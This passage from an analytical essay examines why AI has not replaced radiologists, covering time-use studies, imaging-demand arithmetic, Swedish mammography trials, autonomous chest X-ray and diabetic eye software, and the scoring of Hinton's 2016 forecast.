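| Teaching, meetings, advising doctors, seeing patients and other work | 32.9% |
| Personal time | 7.1% |

Other health staff interrupted the radiologists about six times an hour. Dhanoa and colleagues thought an off-site reader couldn't have handled many of these interruptions, according to Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*.

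Reading's share of the time in the Vancouver study rises from 36% to 39% if personal time is left out, and to 44% if procedures are left out too, which is still less than half. One reader of Mousa's article, which quotes the 36%, had objected that meals shouldn't count as part of the job and that nobody expects AI to perform procedures. The Vancouver study had already excluded interventional radiologists, who would have lowered the share. British radiologists seem to divide their time similarly. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology business intelligence for service planning and workforce modelling* (2020) estimates that a typical diagnostic radiologist may spend only 40% of planned time on reporting. Langlotz uses a higher figure, 67%, which includes performing procedures and averages the Vancouver results with those of a study that focused on a single neuroradiology fellow.

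The 36% figure is a much worse guide to radiologists who work from home, as a commenter on a reprint of Mousa's article pointed out. The Vancouver observer followed only radiologists working in a hospital, before the pandemic made home reading common. A remote radiologist might spend 90% of the day reading scans, though that is a guess.

The rest of the job can also shrink. When the Baltimore Veterans Affairs hospital replaced film with digital images in the 1990s, doctors could look at scans without visiting the radiology department. In-person consultations with radiologists fell by 82% for general radiography and 44% for cross-sectional scans such as CT (Reiner, Siegel and colleagues, 1999). Hospitals can give some tasks to cheaper staff too. At an Australian practice with more than 60 radiologists, one assistant took over nearly 680 hours of work other than reading scans in a year (AuntMinnie's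 *Rad assistants can save practices hundreds of noninterpretive task hours*). That is only about 11 hours per radiologist, so the practice had delegated little of this work.

### How many more scans would keep everyone employed

Suppose reading takes a share s of radiologists' time, and AI removes a fraction r of that reading. If a scan used to take one unit of radiologists' time, including the other work that goes with it, it now takes:

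Hours per scan = 1 − sr

Total hours equal this figure times the number of scans, so they stay constant only if the number of scans grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − sr).

| | s | r | Hours per scan | Rise in scans that keeps total hours constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologist, AI does half the reading | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 22% |
| Hospital radiologist, AI does all the reading | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 56% |
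| Remote radiologist, AI does 90% of the reading | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 426% |

For hospital radiologists, the required growth is large but has precedents. Remote readers would need more than five times as many scans. CT use among older Americans roughly doubled between 2000 and 2016, from 204 to 428 scans per 1,000 people a year, according to *Trends in Use of Medical Imaging in US Health Care Systems* (2019). MRI use among older people in Ontario rose nearly sevenfold over the same period, but from only 13 scans per 1,000.

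The formula assumes that the rest of the job grows in proportion to the number of scans. That is reasonable for choosing protocols, but less so for teaching and meetings. If none of the other work grew and AI halved the reading time, scans would have to double to keep hospital radiologists' hours constant, and if AI did all the reading, extra scans would create no work for radiologists, so no increase would be enough.

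Herpfer, the Virginia economist, expects the other work to expand by itself. "You just expand the time you spend on the other tasks," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez. Radiologists could spend more time with patients and surgeons, but American insurers pay mainly for interpreting scans, so a hospital would need some other reason to pay for those hours.

Langlotz's forecast that growth in scans will outweigh AI's savings depends heavily on how fast scans increase. He projects that AI could cut radiologists' hours by 33% within five years (range 14% to 49%). He doesn't model the growth in scans, but cites a near doubling of cross-sectional imaging over the past decade. Scans would have to increase by 49% in five years to offset a 33% cut. If they doubled in ten years, they would increase by only 41% in five, leaving total hours about 5% lower. Existing vacancies could probably absorb that drop, and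 he calls his 33% the likely upper end. So he may well be right that few radiologists will lose their jobs, but in his central case that depends partly on the current shortage.

### When cheaper reading creates work

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Fiehler (2026) applies this to radiology in *Jevons Paradox*. As AI makes it cheaper and quicker to read another scan, emergency doctors will order CT more readily, and hospitals will need as many radiologists as before, or more.

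Whether that happens depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when cost falls by one percent. The cost can be money or waiting time. If the cost of a scan falls in step with radiologists' hours, and the elasticity is a constant e, then:

Total hours afterwards = (1 − sr)^(1 − e)

Total hours rise only if e is greater than 1. Suppose a hospital radiologist's hours per scan fall to 0.82 of their previous level. With an elasticity of 0.5, doctors order 10% more scans, but total hours still fall by 9%. With an elasticity of 1, scans rise by 22%, which cancels the saving. With an elasticity of 1.5, scans rise by 35% and total hours by 10%. An increase in scans therefore doesn't by itself show that faster reading protects jobs.

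The cost of a scan would fall by a smaller percentage than the radiologist's hours, because a scan also needs a scanner, a room and a technologist. If the radiologist's time made up a fifth of the cost, an 18% saving in that time would make the scan only 3.6% cheaper. The elasticity of demand would then have to be above 5 to keep radiologists' hours constant. Insured patients also pay little of the price. Waiting time may matter more, since it can fall by much more than the cost and affects the doctor who orders the scan.

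### What happened when hospitals gave up film

Radiology already became much more efficient once, in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital archives. Staff had needed to develop the film, carry it around and hang it on a lightbox. Mousa offers this change as a precedent for AI. At one hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. American imaging per insured patient rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008, and radiologists kept their jobs.

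The 98% figure is doubtful. Mousa places the study in Vancouver, but its lead researcher, Luigi Lepanto, worked at the University of Montreal Hospital, according to Ridley's *RIS-PACS integration delivers improved interpretation, reporting times* (2003). *Dictation Turnaround Time and Productivity Following PACS Implementation* (Lepanto, Paré and colleagues, 2005), an earlier report from the same project, covers 20,126 examinations and gives the CT gain as 46%. The hospital also introduced faster, multi-slice CT scanners around the same time. Productivity here meant the number of studies dictated per full-time radiologist, so it would also have risen if the new scanners had produced more studies for the same staff to read.

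Gains elsewhere were mostly smaller. St George's Hospital in London reported an 18% gain (Health Imaging's *PACS powers productivity improvements*), and most estimates were between 10% and 20%, according to Singh, Aviv and colleagues in *Increased Cross-sectional Imaging Workload for the Radiologist*.

Even the 27% gain for X-rays is hard to turn into an elasticity. Assuming cost fell in proportion to radiologists' hours per scan, the elasticity was above 1 only if cheaper reading by itself raised the number of scans by more than 27%, nearly half of the 60% increase. CT scans per Medicare patient rose by 73% between 2001 and 2008, so whether radiologists spent more or less time on CT per patient depends on which productivity figure is right. Their hours per patient rose by about 19% if productivity rose by 46%, but fell by about 13% if it rose by 98%.

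Other changes could account for much of the growth. *Study documents decline in imaging use since 2001* (Yee, 2017) describes the source of the Medicare figures, a study led by David Levin of Thomas Jefferson University. Levin's team attributed the boom to better scanners, new uses such as CT of the heart's arteries, patients who had read about scans online, fear of malpractice suits, and fees high enough for doctors to install their own machines. None of these required radiologists to read faster. American fees and lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, because CT use among older people in Ontario rose from 161 to 409 per 1,000, an even faster increase than in the United States.

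The Baltimore hospital provides better evidence that going digital itself increased demand. Between 1993 and 1996, examinations per inpatient day rose by 82% there, compared with 38% at a similar veterans' hospital in Philadelphia that still used film and 11% at veterans' hospitals nationally. Outpatient examinations per visit rose by 21% in Baltimore and 1% in Philadelphia. But this was only one hospital, and quicker access to the images may have mattered as much as quicker reading.

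Then the growth stopped, although hospitals kept their digital archives. Imaging per 1,000 Medicare patients rose from 3,873 examinations in 2003 to 4,422 in 2008, then fell to 3,410 by 2016, according to *New study confirms stabilization of imaging use* (Yee, 2020). Use by privately insured patients also peaked in 2008 or 2009, but stayed above its 2003 level. A plateau is compatible with Jevons's argument, since a one-off fall in cost should cause a one-off rise in use. The drop among Medicare patients seems harder to reconcile with it, but some of that drop came from changes in how examinations were counted. From 2011, for example, Medicare counted a CT of the abdomen and pelvis as one examination instead of two. When Levin's team measured the amount of work involved, CT use per Medicare patient stayed roughly flat after 2008. Medicare had begun cutting its imaging fees in 2007, so payment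 probably affected the number of scans at least as much as the cost of reading them did.

Radiologists also spent some of the time they saved on larger scans. Singh and colleagues found that the number of images per study had increased by 710% for CT and 524% for MRI since digital archives arrived. Yee's *Flood of image data threatens to swamp radiologists* reports that radiologists at the Mayo Clinic went from viewing three cross-sectional images a minute in 1999 to 16. The labour formula leaves this out because it treats every scan as the same amount of work. If AI makes it easier to review thousands of images, scanners may produce more of them, and radiologists could stay busy even if the number of patients scanned doesn't increase.

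### Why demand has grown during the AI years

Radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, or about 3% a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the rising demand partly to AI tools that have made imaging cheaper and faster. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that hospitals were hiring more radiologists "as a result of AI". If they were right, doctors would probably be getting results sooner or paying less for them.

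For Medicare outpatients, the average time between a scan and its interpretation rose from about 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits*. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports that it rose another 27% in 2024, to about six hours. (AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* gives 33.4% for that year, but this appears to be 2024's share of the whole decade's increase.) AI may have kept the wait from growing even longer, but the wait didn't shrink, so shorter waits can't have attracted the extra scans.

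AI also seems to save too little labour to explain the growth in scans. Langlotz found only weak evidence that detection software speeds up the reading of chest X-rays, and none for other kinds of scan. Even if AI had cut the hours and cost of every scan by 5%, the elasticity of demand would have to be above 4 to explain a 25% rise in scans. With an elasticity of 1, scans would have risen by only about 5%. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) reports that AI has not yet eased costs or workloads, partly because hospitals have to check and oversee it closely.

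Christensen, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055*, estimate that American imaging will grow by 17% to 27% between 2023 and 2055, depending on the type of scan, if people of a given age, sex and insurance type keep having as many scans as they do now. Ageing, which people often name as the main cause of rising demand, accounts for 12% to 27% of that increase, and population growth accounts for the rest. Together they add less than 1% a year, so they probably explain less than half of the recent growth in caseloads. Wider insurance coverage after the Affordable Care Act may explain some of the remainder.

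New uses for scans are another likely cause. *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future* reviewed recent imaging research and judged that nearly half of the directly usable findings would add to radiologists' work, while fewer than 5% would reduce it. Most of the AI studies it covered would also add work. AI can measure calcium in the heart's arteries on a chest CT ordered for another reason, but a radiologist then has to check and report the result, and the patient may need more tests. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* warns that screening low-risk people this way will produce many false alarms. This growth could keep radiologists employed, but it comes from AI finding more to report, not from scans becoming cheaper to read.

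The Jevons explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. Fiehler thinks AI will almost certainly increase radiologists' workload, but concedes there is so far "not much actual AI involvement" in the growing number of scans. The move from film suggests that demand can rise sharply when images become easier to get, and today's long waits suggest that some demand is going unmet. If drafting software saves as much time as the early tests indicate, hospitals will probably use the first hours it frees to clear the backlog. A comparison like the one between Baltimore and Philadelphia could then show whether doctors at hospitals with the software start ordering more scans than those at similar hospitals without it. It could also show whether the extra scans take radiologists more time than the software saves.

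## Where AI replaces a human reader, and what that says about the causes

In most hospitals, all the obstacles described so far apply at once, so it is hard to tell which of them keeps radiologists reading scans. For a few kinds of image, software has replaced a second doctor's reading, issues results that no doctor checks, or reads images where there is no doctor to read them. Each of these cases lacks some of the usual obstacles, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each obstacle matters.

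### One radiologist instead of two

The best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening supported by AI.

A program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 or more, they could also see marks on suspicious spots after first looking at the unmarked images. The software replaced most second readings, but a human still read every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

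*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported interim results for the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, 92% of mammograms scored below 10 and so went to a single reader. Radiologists did 46,345 readings in that group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the double-reading group. At 50 mammograms an hour, that would save one radiologist about 4.6 months of work, although the trial did not measure reading time.

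*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) contains the full results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) contains the raw counts.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
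| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers that appear between screenings, which are often more aggressive than those found at screening, were 12% less common with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anywhere between 35% fewer and 18% more. The trial was designed mainly to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

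The gain in sensitivity is significant but harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra ones would probably not have been found within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. In the interim results, the AI group had 60 cancers that had not spread into the surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the other group, and such cancers are the most likely to be harmless. Lång wants data from later screening rounds before judging the long-term benefits.

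These results are much better than those of computer-aided detection (CAD), which raised false alarms without finding more cancers. Better software is one reason, and the trial's design may be another, because it tried to use automation bias. Lång and colleagues expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms, and high scores to make them less likely to dismiss cancers. They also hid the software's marks on the roughly 70% of mammograms rated low-risk.

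The single human reading that remained added little for mammograms with the lowest scores. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 mammograms that scored 1 to 7 in the interim results, or about one for every 5,000 they read. If the software had cleared all of these alone, radiologists would have done roughly 81% fewer readings than with double reading. Screening would still have found 238 cancers in the AI group, compared with 203 in the other group. This is an after-the-fact calculation for one program at one centre, and the trial did not test it.

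The law is part of the reason a radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial. Lång and colleagues write that leaving the final decision to a radiologist reduces false positives and is a practical way to meet legal requirements, while the law on AI as a standalone reader is uncertain. Jessie Gommers, first author of the full results, told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist has to read each mammogram. She is right about what the trial tested, but a 44% drop in readings is still a large reduction in work.

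Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did compare AI alone with two radiologists. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. In September 2026 the software company Lunit announced that its program would act as an autonomous second reader in Stockholm (Hall, 2026, in *The Reading Room Podcast*). Britain is still testing AI in a trial called EDITH, which has £11 million in government funding. In November 2026 Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) still described the trial's findings as yet to come.

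None of this carries over easily to a country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. In Korea's single-reader programme, software raised the cancer detection rate by 13.8%, but there was no second reading to remove. American rules also require only one reader. Katz wants to remove that reader from normal mammograms in New York's public hospitals, a much bigger step than the one MASAI tested. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is now "better than human beings" at spotting breast cancer. ScreenTrustCAD suggests that AI is about as good as two radiologists at finding it, but a reader also has to avoid flagging healthy women, and an American-approved program flagged many more of them than radiologists did.

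### Clearing normal scans without a doctor

ChestLink, which signs off normal chest X-rays, has had its European certificate since March 2022. There seems to be no public count of how many X-rays it has reported alone. Before certification, it processed more than 500,000 in pilots where people checked its reports, according to HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*. Its maker, Oxipit, says in *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* that it can report on 40% of healthy patients' X-rays at a clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, but that figure doesn't measure how often it actually does so.

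Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands is a better-documented case. The hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and about half are normal. In tests on some 20,000 X-rays, ChestLink could clear 15% to 20% of them with a sensitivity of 99.9%. But the hospital does not let it report alone, because Dutch law requires a physician to validate a diagnosis before it goes out, according to Oxipit. (The company also cites the EU's AI Act, but that law's duty of human oversight will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, as The Next Web points out.)

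Even if Dutch law let ChestLink work alone, Leiden would save little staff time, because the software's accuracy and narrow coverage limit how many examinations it could clear. Staff spend three to four minutes on each chest X-ray, so clearing 15% to 20% of them would save between 170 and 310 hours a year, less than a sixth of one full-time job. Those X-rays make up only about 3% of the hospital's 137,000 yearly examinations.

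British law has the same effect. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign the report, so autonomous reporting is illegal whatever certificate the software has. The paper also cites studies in which software set to a sensitivity above 99% had a specificity of only 28% to 67%, which would leave between a third and nearly three-quarters of healthy patients' X-rays for a radiologist to read. Public opinion may slow any change in the law. In one survey it cites, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

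Vara received its certificate for clearing normal mammograms in September 2026, so there is not yet much use to measure. The certificate covers only organised screening, so a radiologist would still read the mammogram of a woman who has found a lump. Clinics can use the AI this way only if their country's screening guidelines allow it, and Vara itself says programmes won't adopt it immediately.

Vara claims that the algorithms' performance had little to do with why this took ten years. It credits the certificate to a monitoring system that tracks each site's results and equipment, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if they move outside set limits. But the system guards against distribution shift, which is also a performance problem, so Vara's claim counts less against the accuracy explanation than it seems to.

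Vara's main evidence is *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. But, as The Next Web notes, the radiologists chose when to use the AI, and the study tested AI-supported double reading, not software clearing mammograms alone. Vara's software has been widely used in its other roles for years, but the version that works without a doctor is used almost nowhere. The company says that more than half of Germany's screening programme runs on its software, although its figures range from roughly 50% to over 60%.

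### Diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is a program from outside radiology that shows what happens when the law lets software read images alone. It analyses photographs of the back of the eye, taken at an ordinary clinic, for damage caused by diabetes. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 to give a result without a doctor reading the images. In its main trial, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

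The permission covers only adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of the eye disease. The software checks only for that disease, and only for cases that are more than mild. The photographs must be at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and if glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils them, the software has to stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist, as Mousa describes. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, will pay for harm caused by a wrong result if the clinic has kept to these conditions. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls that arrangement exceptional.

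Payment took longer to arrange than authorisation. The American Diabetes Association endorsed this use of AI in its 2020 standards of care, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, and a billing code followed in January 2021. From then on, it faced much lower legal, liability and payment obstacles than any radiology product in the United States.

Even so, use stayed very low. A study of American health records found that only 0.09% of patients with diabetes had received an AI eye test under the new code (Hutton, 2024, *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*). The rate was 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023. Over the same two years, use of older remote services, in which a person reads the photographs, rose by 185%.

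*Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found 15,097 claims for AI eye tests by June 2023. Its database covers perhaps 40% of American claims, which would imply about 38,000 tests nationally in two and a half years. Wu and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, whereas the health records show a flat rate. The two datasets cover different patients, so the trend is uncertain, but both totals are tiny. The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, so the number of customers is a poor measure of use. All of the usage figures stop in 2023, and use may have grown since.

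Price is part of the explanation. According to KFF Health News, Medicare set its payment at $45.36 a test in 2021, the median rate that private insurers negotiated was $127.81, and the camera can cost up to $20,000. At Medicare's rate, a clinic would need about 440 tests to pay for a $20,000 camera, before any fee for the software. The clinic also has to fit the test into its appointments, and eye specialists still see the patients the software refers.

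The system probably doesn't take much work from those specialists either. Fewer than two-thirds of Americans with diabetes have the recommended yearly eye examination, so many of the people it tests would otherwise have gone unexamined. An autonomous reader can also increase the demand for doctors. In a Johns Hopkins study of 3,745 patients, introducing the system in primary care was associated with more at-risk patients going to an eye clinic (*Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, 2026).

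Scotland adopted automated triage of eye photographs in 2011, seven years before the FDA authorised IDx-DR. Retinal Physician argues that large reductions in blindness require a centralised screening programme, and the United States has no national one. Software that reduces the readers' work is clearly useful to a programme that already invites patients, takes the photographs and pays the readers. An American family doctor has to buy a camera and set up a new service to use it.

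### Tuberculosis screening

In 2021 the World Health Organization issued a recommendation that allows tuberculosis screening programmes to use software instead of human readers to interpret chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. The software gives each X-ray a score, and anyone who scores above the cut-off has a laboratory test, usually of sputum. Many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists, so without the software people may wait a long time for a reading or never get one.

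ChestLink and tuberculosis software both read chest X-rays, so they differ mainly in the task around the image. ChestLink has to exclude every abnormality that a radiologist would report. Tuberculosis software only has to flag possible tuberculosis, and a laboratory test corrects its false alarms. A missed case is still dangerous, but the software only has to do better than whatever else the programme could offer. It also displaces few radiologists, and no one loses a fee in places where X-rays had no paid reader. Tuberculosis screening is therefore good evidence that AI can work as a reader, but weak evidence about what would happen in a well-staffed hospital.

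### Mousa's explanation and the case for rules

Mousa gives three reasons why AI hasn't replaced radiologists. Models do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, partly because makers test many of them at only one site each. Regulators and insurers resist fully autonomous software. And reading images is only a minority of a radiologist's work, so even an AI that read perfectly would replace only a small share of the job. She adds that demand for scans may rise as reading gets cheaper. She doesn't rank the three reasons, but she concludes that better models alone can't remove many of the hurdles.

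Katz and Harrison.ai attribute AI's failure to replace radiologists almost entirely to the rules. The cases where AI does replace a human reader allow a partial test of both accounts and of the other explanations in earlier sections.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Whether that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in hospitals | AI replaces readers once it does well in real use | Partly. It fits Swedish screening, but Leiden doesn't let ChestLink work alone despite good local tests |
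| Narrow coverage | AI replaces readers where an image has to answer one question | Yes, for breast cancer, eye disease and tuberculosis. ChestLink, with a broader task, can clear only some normal X-rays |
| How doctors use AI | Radiologists do no better with AI than without it | No, at least in MASAI, where they found more cancers with the same specificity |
| Rules | AI reads alone where the law allows it, and not elsewhere | Half right. The law stops it in Leiden and Britain, but permission has not made IDx-DR common |
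| Liability | Use grows once someone else agrees to pay for errors | No sign of it with IDx-DR by 2023 |
| Payment | Use is higher where the buyer keeps the savings | It fits the public programmes in Sweden and Scotland, and IDx-DR's low fee |
| Rest of the job | AI takes over readings without making radiologists redundant | Consistent with every case, but AI does most of a radiologist's reading in none of them |

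The strongest evidence for the claim that rules are the main obstacle comes from Leiden and Britain, where a hospital could have certified software and still not be allowed to use it without a human reader. IDx-DR is evidence against the claim. Its makers won regulatory approval, accepted liability and obtained a billing code, but most clinics still didn't use it.

The limited success of assistive AI, which American hospitals can already buy, also counts against it. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those trying out or deploying it in radiology reported a high degree of success.

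Mousa's account fits more of the cases, but its three parts explain different things. Poor performance and legal hurdles can explain why software doesn't read scans alone. The rest of a radiologist's job only determines what happens to radiologists after software has taken over the reading, so it has hardly mattered yet. Mousa's point about performance is out of date for screening mammograms, where AI has done well in a large randomised trial, but it still holds for most other scans. About 60% of models, she writes, are for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American imaging.

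### Which obstacle mattered when

An obstacle was binding in a given year if removing it alone would have let AI take over a substantial number of readings. Whether an obstacle was binding depends on the type of scan as well as the year.

In nearly all of radiology, the software was the limiting factor from 2016 until at least 2020. The products were narrow, and nobody had properly tested whether they could replace a reader. Lång and colleagues searched for prospective trials of AI in mammography published by the end of 2020 and found none. If governments had stopped requiring a radiologist's signature in 2017, hospitals would have had very little software fit to use without a radiologist.

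Screening mammography changed first. After MASAI's interim results in 2023, European programmes had reasonable evidence for dropping most second readings, and the remaining obstacles were mainly guidelines, purchasing and caution about relying on a single trial. No product had a European certificate for replacing the last human reader until September 2026, and national guidelines are now the next obstacle. In the United States, authorisation, federal rules and payment are still obstacles.

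For normal chest X-rays, national law has been the main thing limiting AI in the Netherlands and Britain since ChestLink was certified in 2022, though only for the minority of X-rays that the software can clear. For diabetic eye disease in the United States, payment was probably the main limit between the FDA's authorisation in 2018 and the introduction of a billing code in 2021. Since then, the low fee, the cost of equipment and the lack of an organised screening programme look more important than the law.

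For nearly the whole decade, limited software was the main obstacle to replacing radiologists on CT and MRI, which take up much of a hospital radiologist's reading time. RADAR's results on abdominal CT, which appeared only in September 2026, may be the first sign of that changing. Over the whole period, software limits therefore explain more of why AI did not replace radiologists than rules do. Rules matter most for the simple, common images that software can already read.

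The dates make that ranking look more secure than it is. Regulators responded to evidence, so accuracy and permission tended to arrive together. The FDA authorised IDx-DR because a trial showed that it worked on a narrow task. A broader or less accurate product might have failed because it didn't work well enough or because it wasn't authorised. Rules also affect what companies build. If American law had allowed software to sign reports in 2016, more money might have gone into broad products and the software might have become good enough sooner, though comparing existing products can't show how much sooner.

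The effects of payment are just as hard to isolate. Sweden and Scotland have public programmes that keep the savings from faster reading, but those programmes also choose their own software, collect results centrally and screen large numbers of mostly healthy people. Any of these could explain why they adopted AI early. Where the law requires a doctor's signature, hospitals and insurers never have to decide whether to accept the risk of doing without one, so their attitude to liability is unknown.

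Leiden could provide a cleaner test, because it already has ChestLink, has checked it on its own X-rays and connected it to its archive. If Dutch law changed and the hospital let ChestLink report alone within a few months, the signature requirement would have been the main obstacle there. If doctors there still checked every X-ray a year later, liability, trust or the small saving would be a better explanation.

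## What the case teaches about forecasting

Most of the obstacles that kept radiologists reading scans already existed when Hinton spoke in 2016, and a forecaster could have looked them up. But his forecast was more accurate about software than about jobs, so the two predictions need to be scored separately.

### Scoring Hinton at five and ten years

Hinton gave deep learning five years, or perhaps ten, so his deadlines were 27 October 2021 and 27 October 2026. He didn't define success, so whoever scores his forecast has to define it. The criteria in this table are strict enough that meeting all of them would have justified his advice to stop training radiologists.

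| Forecast | What would count as right | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Software reads most kinds of scan better than the average radiologist, including at hospitals new to it | Wrong | Partly right: abdominal CT, probably screening mammograms |
| Deployment | Software issues the final result for a quarter of the scans radiologists would otherwise read | Wrong | Wrong |
| Employment | Hospitals need fewer radiologists, so pay and vacancies fall | Wrong | Wrong |

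Whether Hinton's prediction about AI's capability came true depends heavily on how "better than radiologists" is interpreted. A forecaster who accepted one finding in one test could have declared him right in 2017, when CheXNet slightly outscored the average of four radiologists on pneumonia. But if AI must beat every radiologist, he could still be called wrong, because three senior radiologists beat RADAR on abdominal CT.

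The deployment threshold of a quarter is arbitrary, but 5% would probably give the same answer. A looser criterion, such as hospitals using AI widely, would make Hinton right. The Mayo Clinic's radiology department uses more than 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, and over the same period its radiologists increased from about 260 to more than 400. High accuracy in tests doesn't settle the matter either. Delve's *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act* reports that ChestLink has a sensitivity of up to 99.8% for critical findings, compared with 72% to 93% for radiologists, but gives no specificity alongside that comparison. Few hospitals let the software issue reports without a radiologist.

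Someone who checked the employment figures early could have wrongly concluded that the decline Hinton predicted had begun. Handel, writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2022, cites yearly American Medical Association counts in which the number of radiologists who mainly care for patients grew by only 1.6% between 2016 and 2019, compared with an average of 15% per decade since 2000. But the number had also been flat from 2013 to 2016, before there was any software that could have caused it. Pay, which has risen, is a better guide to demand because, as West points out, the supply of radiologists is artificially limited.

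Hinton's confidence made his error worse. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. If "completely obvious" means 95%, his five-year capability forecast scores 0.90, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

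### Facts available in 2016

Even if Hinton had been right about the software and it could read every scan without error by 2021, American rules would still have required a physician to interpret each mammogram. Medicare and Medicaid, the program for poorer Americans, would still have paid only if a licensed physician did the final read, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. A forecaster who knew those two facts would have predicted almost no American deployment without a doctor until the law changed, however good the software became.

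How radiologists spend their time matters more for the employment forecast. When Hinton spoke, the Vancouver study had been public for three years. It found that hospital radiologists spent 36% of their working time reading images, so even perfect image-reading software would have left them with nearly two-thirds of their work.

When radiologists read abdominal CT scans with RADAR's prompts, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and they spent 30.7% less time on each case, according to 澎湃新闻. Given the same 36% figure, achieving that saving on every kind of scan would free about 11% of a hospital radiologist's hours (0.36 × 0.307). Caseloads growing by 3% a year would use up those hours in about four years.

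The software that hospitals had was imperfect, so the consequences of its errors mattered a great deal. In breast screening, most of the women flagged by even a fairly accurate program would be healthy, and someone would have to examine them all. Someone would also be liable for the cancers the program missed. The disappointing record of computer-aided detection was also public by 2015.

None of these facts would have corrected Hinton's timetable for the software itself, which was an error within his own field. Five years after his prediction, the products were too narrow to replace a radiologist, even in a hospital with no rules or insurers.

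### Who did better between 2016 and 2018

Most of the forecasters who did better had studied something besides the software. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb looked at what radiologists do. Siegel asked how long approval would take and who would insure the machine. Erickson gave one date for simple studies, such as chest X-rays, and another for the rest of diagnostic imaging.

The Economist, which told trainees in 2018 that they could probably carry on, combined several of these approaches. It considered the mix of tasks in the job, the narrowness of deep learning and the extra demand that cheaper scans might create. It also looked at earlier technologies, noting that factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of replacing steam with electricity, and expected companies in tightly regulated fields such as medicine to be slow with AI too.

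The paper's advice was right, but some of its reasoning has held up poorly. It predicted that AI would remain narrow "for the foreseeable future", but eight years later one model checks an abdominal scan for 146 findings. It also predicted that AI would make radiology cheaper and so increase demand. Demand has grown, but there is little evidence that AI caused it. A forecaster who applied the whole argument to another profession might therefore be wrong, and would do better to ask, as the paper did, what the job involves and how long earlier technologies took to spread.

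### The canary argument

Gans argues that because radiology was "a job at clear risk", the fact that it is doing well should make people more confident that AI will not displace workers generally. Radiology is like the canary that miners used to take underground because toxic gas would kill it before it killed them. A live canary meant that the air was safe, although a dead one might have died of something else. Gans concedes that the signal is imperfect but calls the case "very informative".

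Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a probability after new evidence, can show how informative it is. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that AI will eventually displace workers widely. They also think radiologists had a 60% chance of still being in work in 2026 if wide displacement is coming, and a 90% chance if it isn't. Then:

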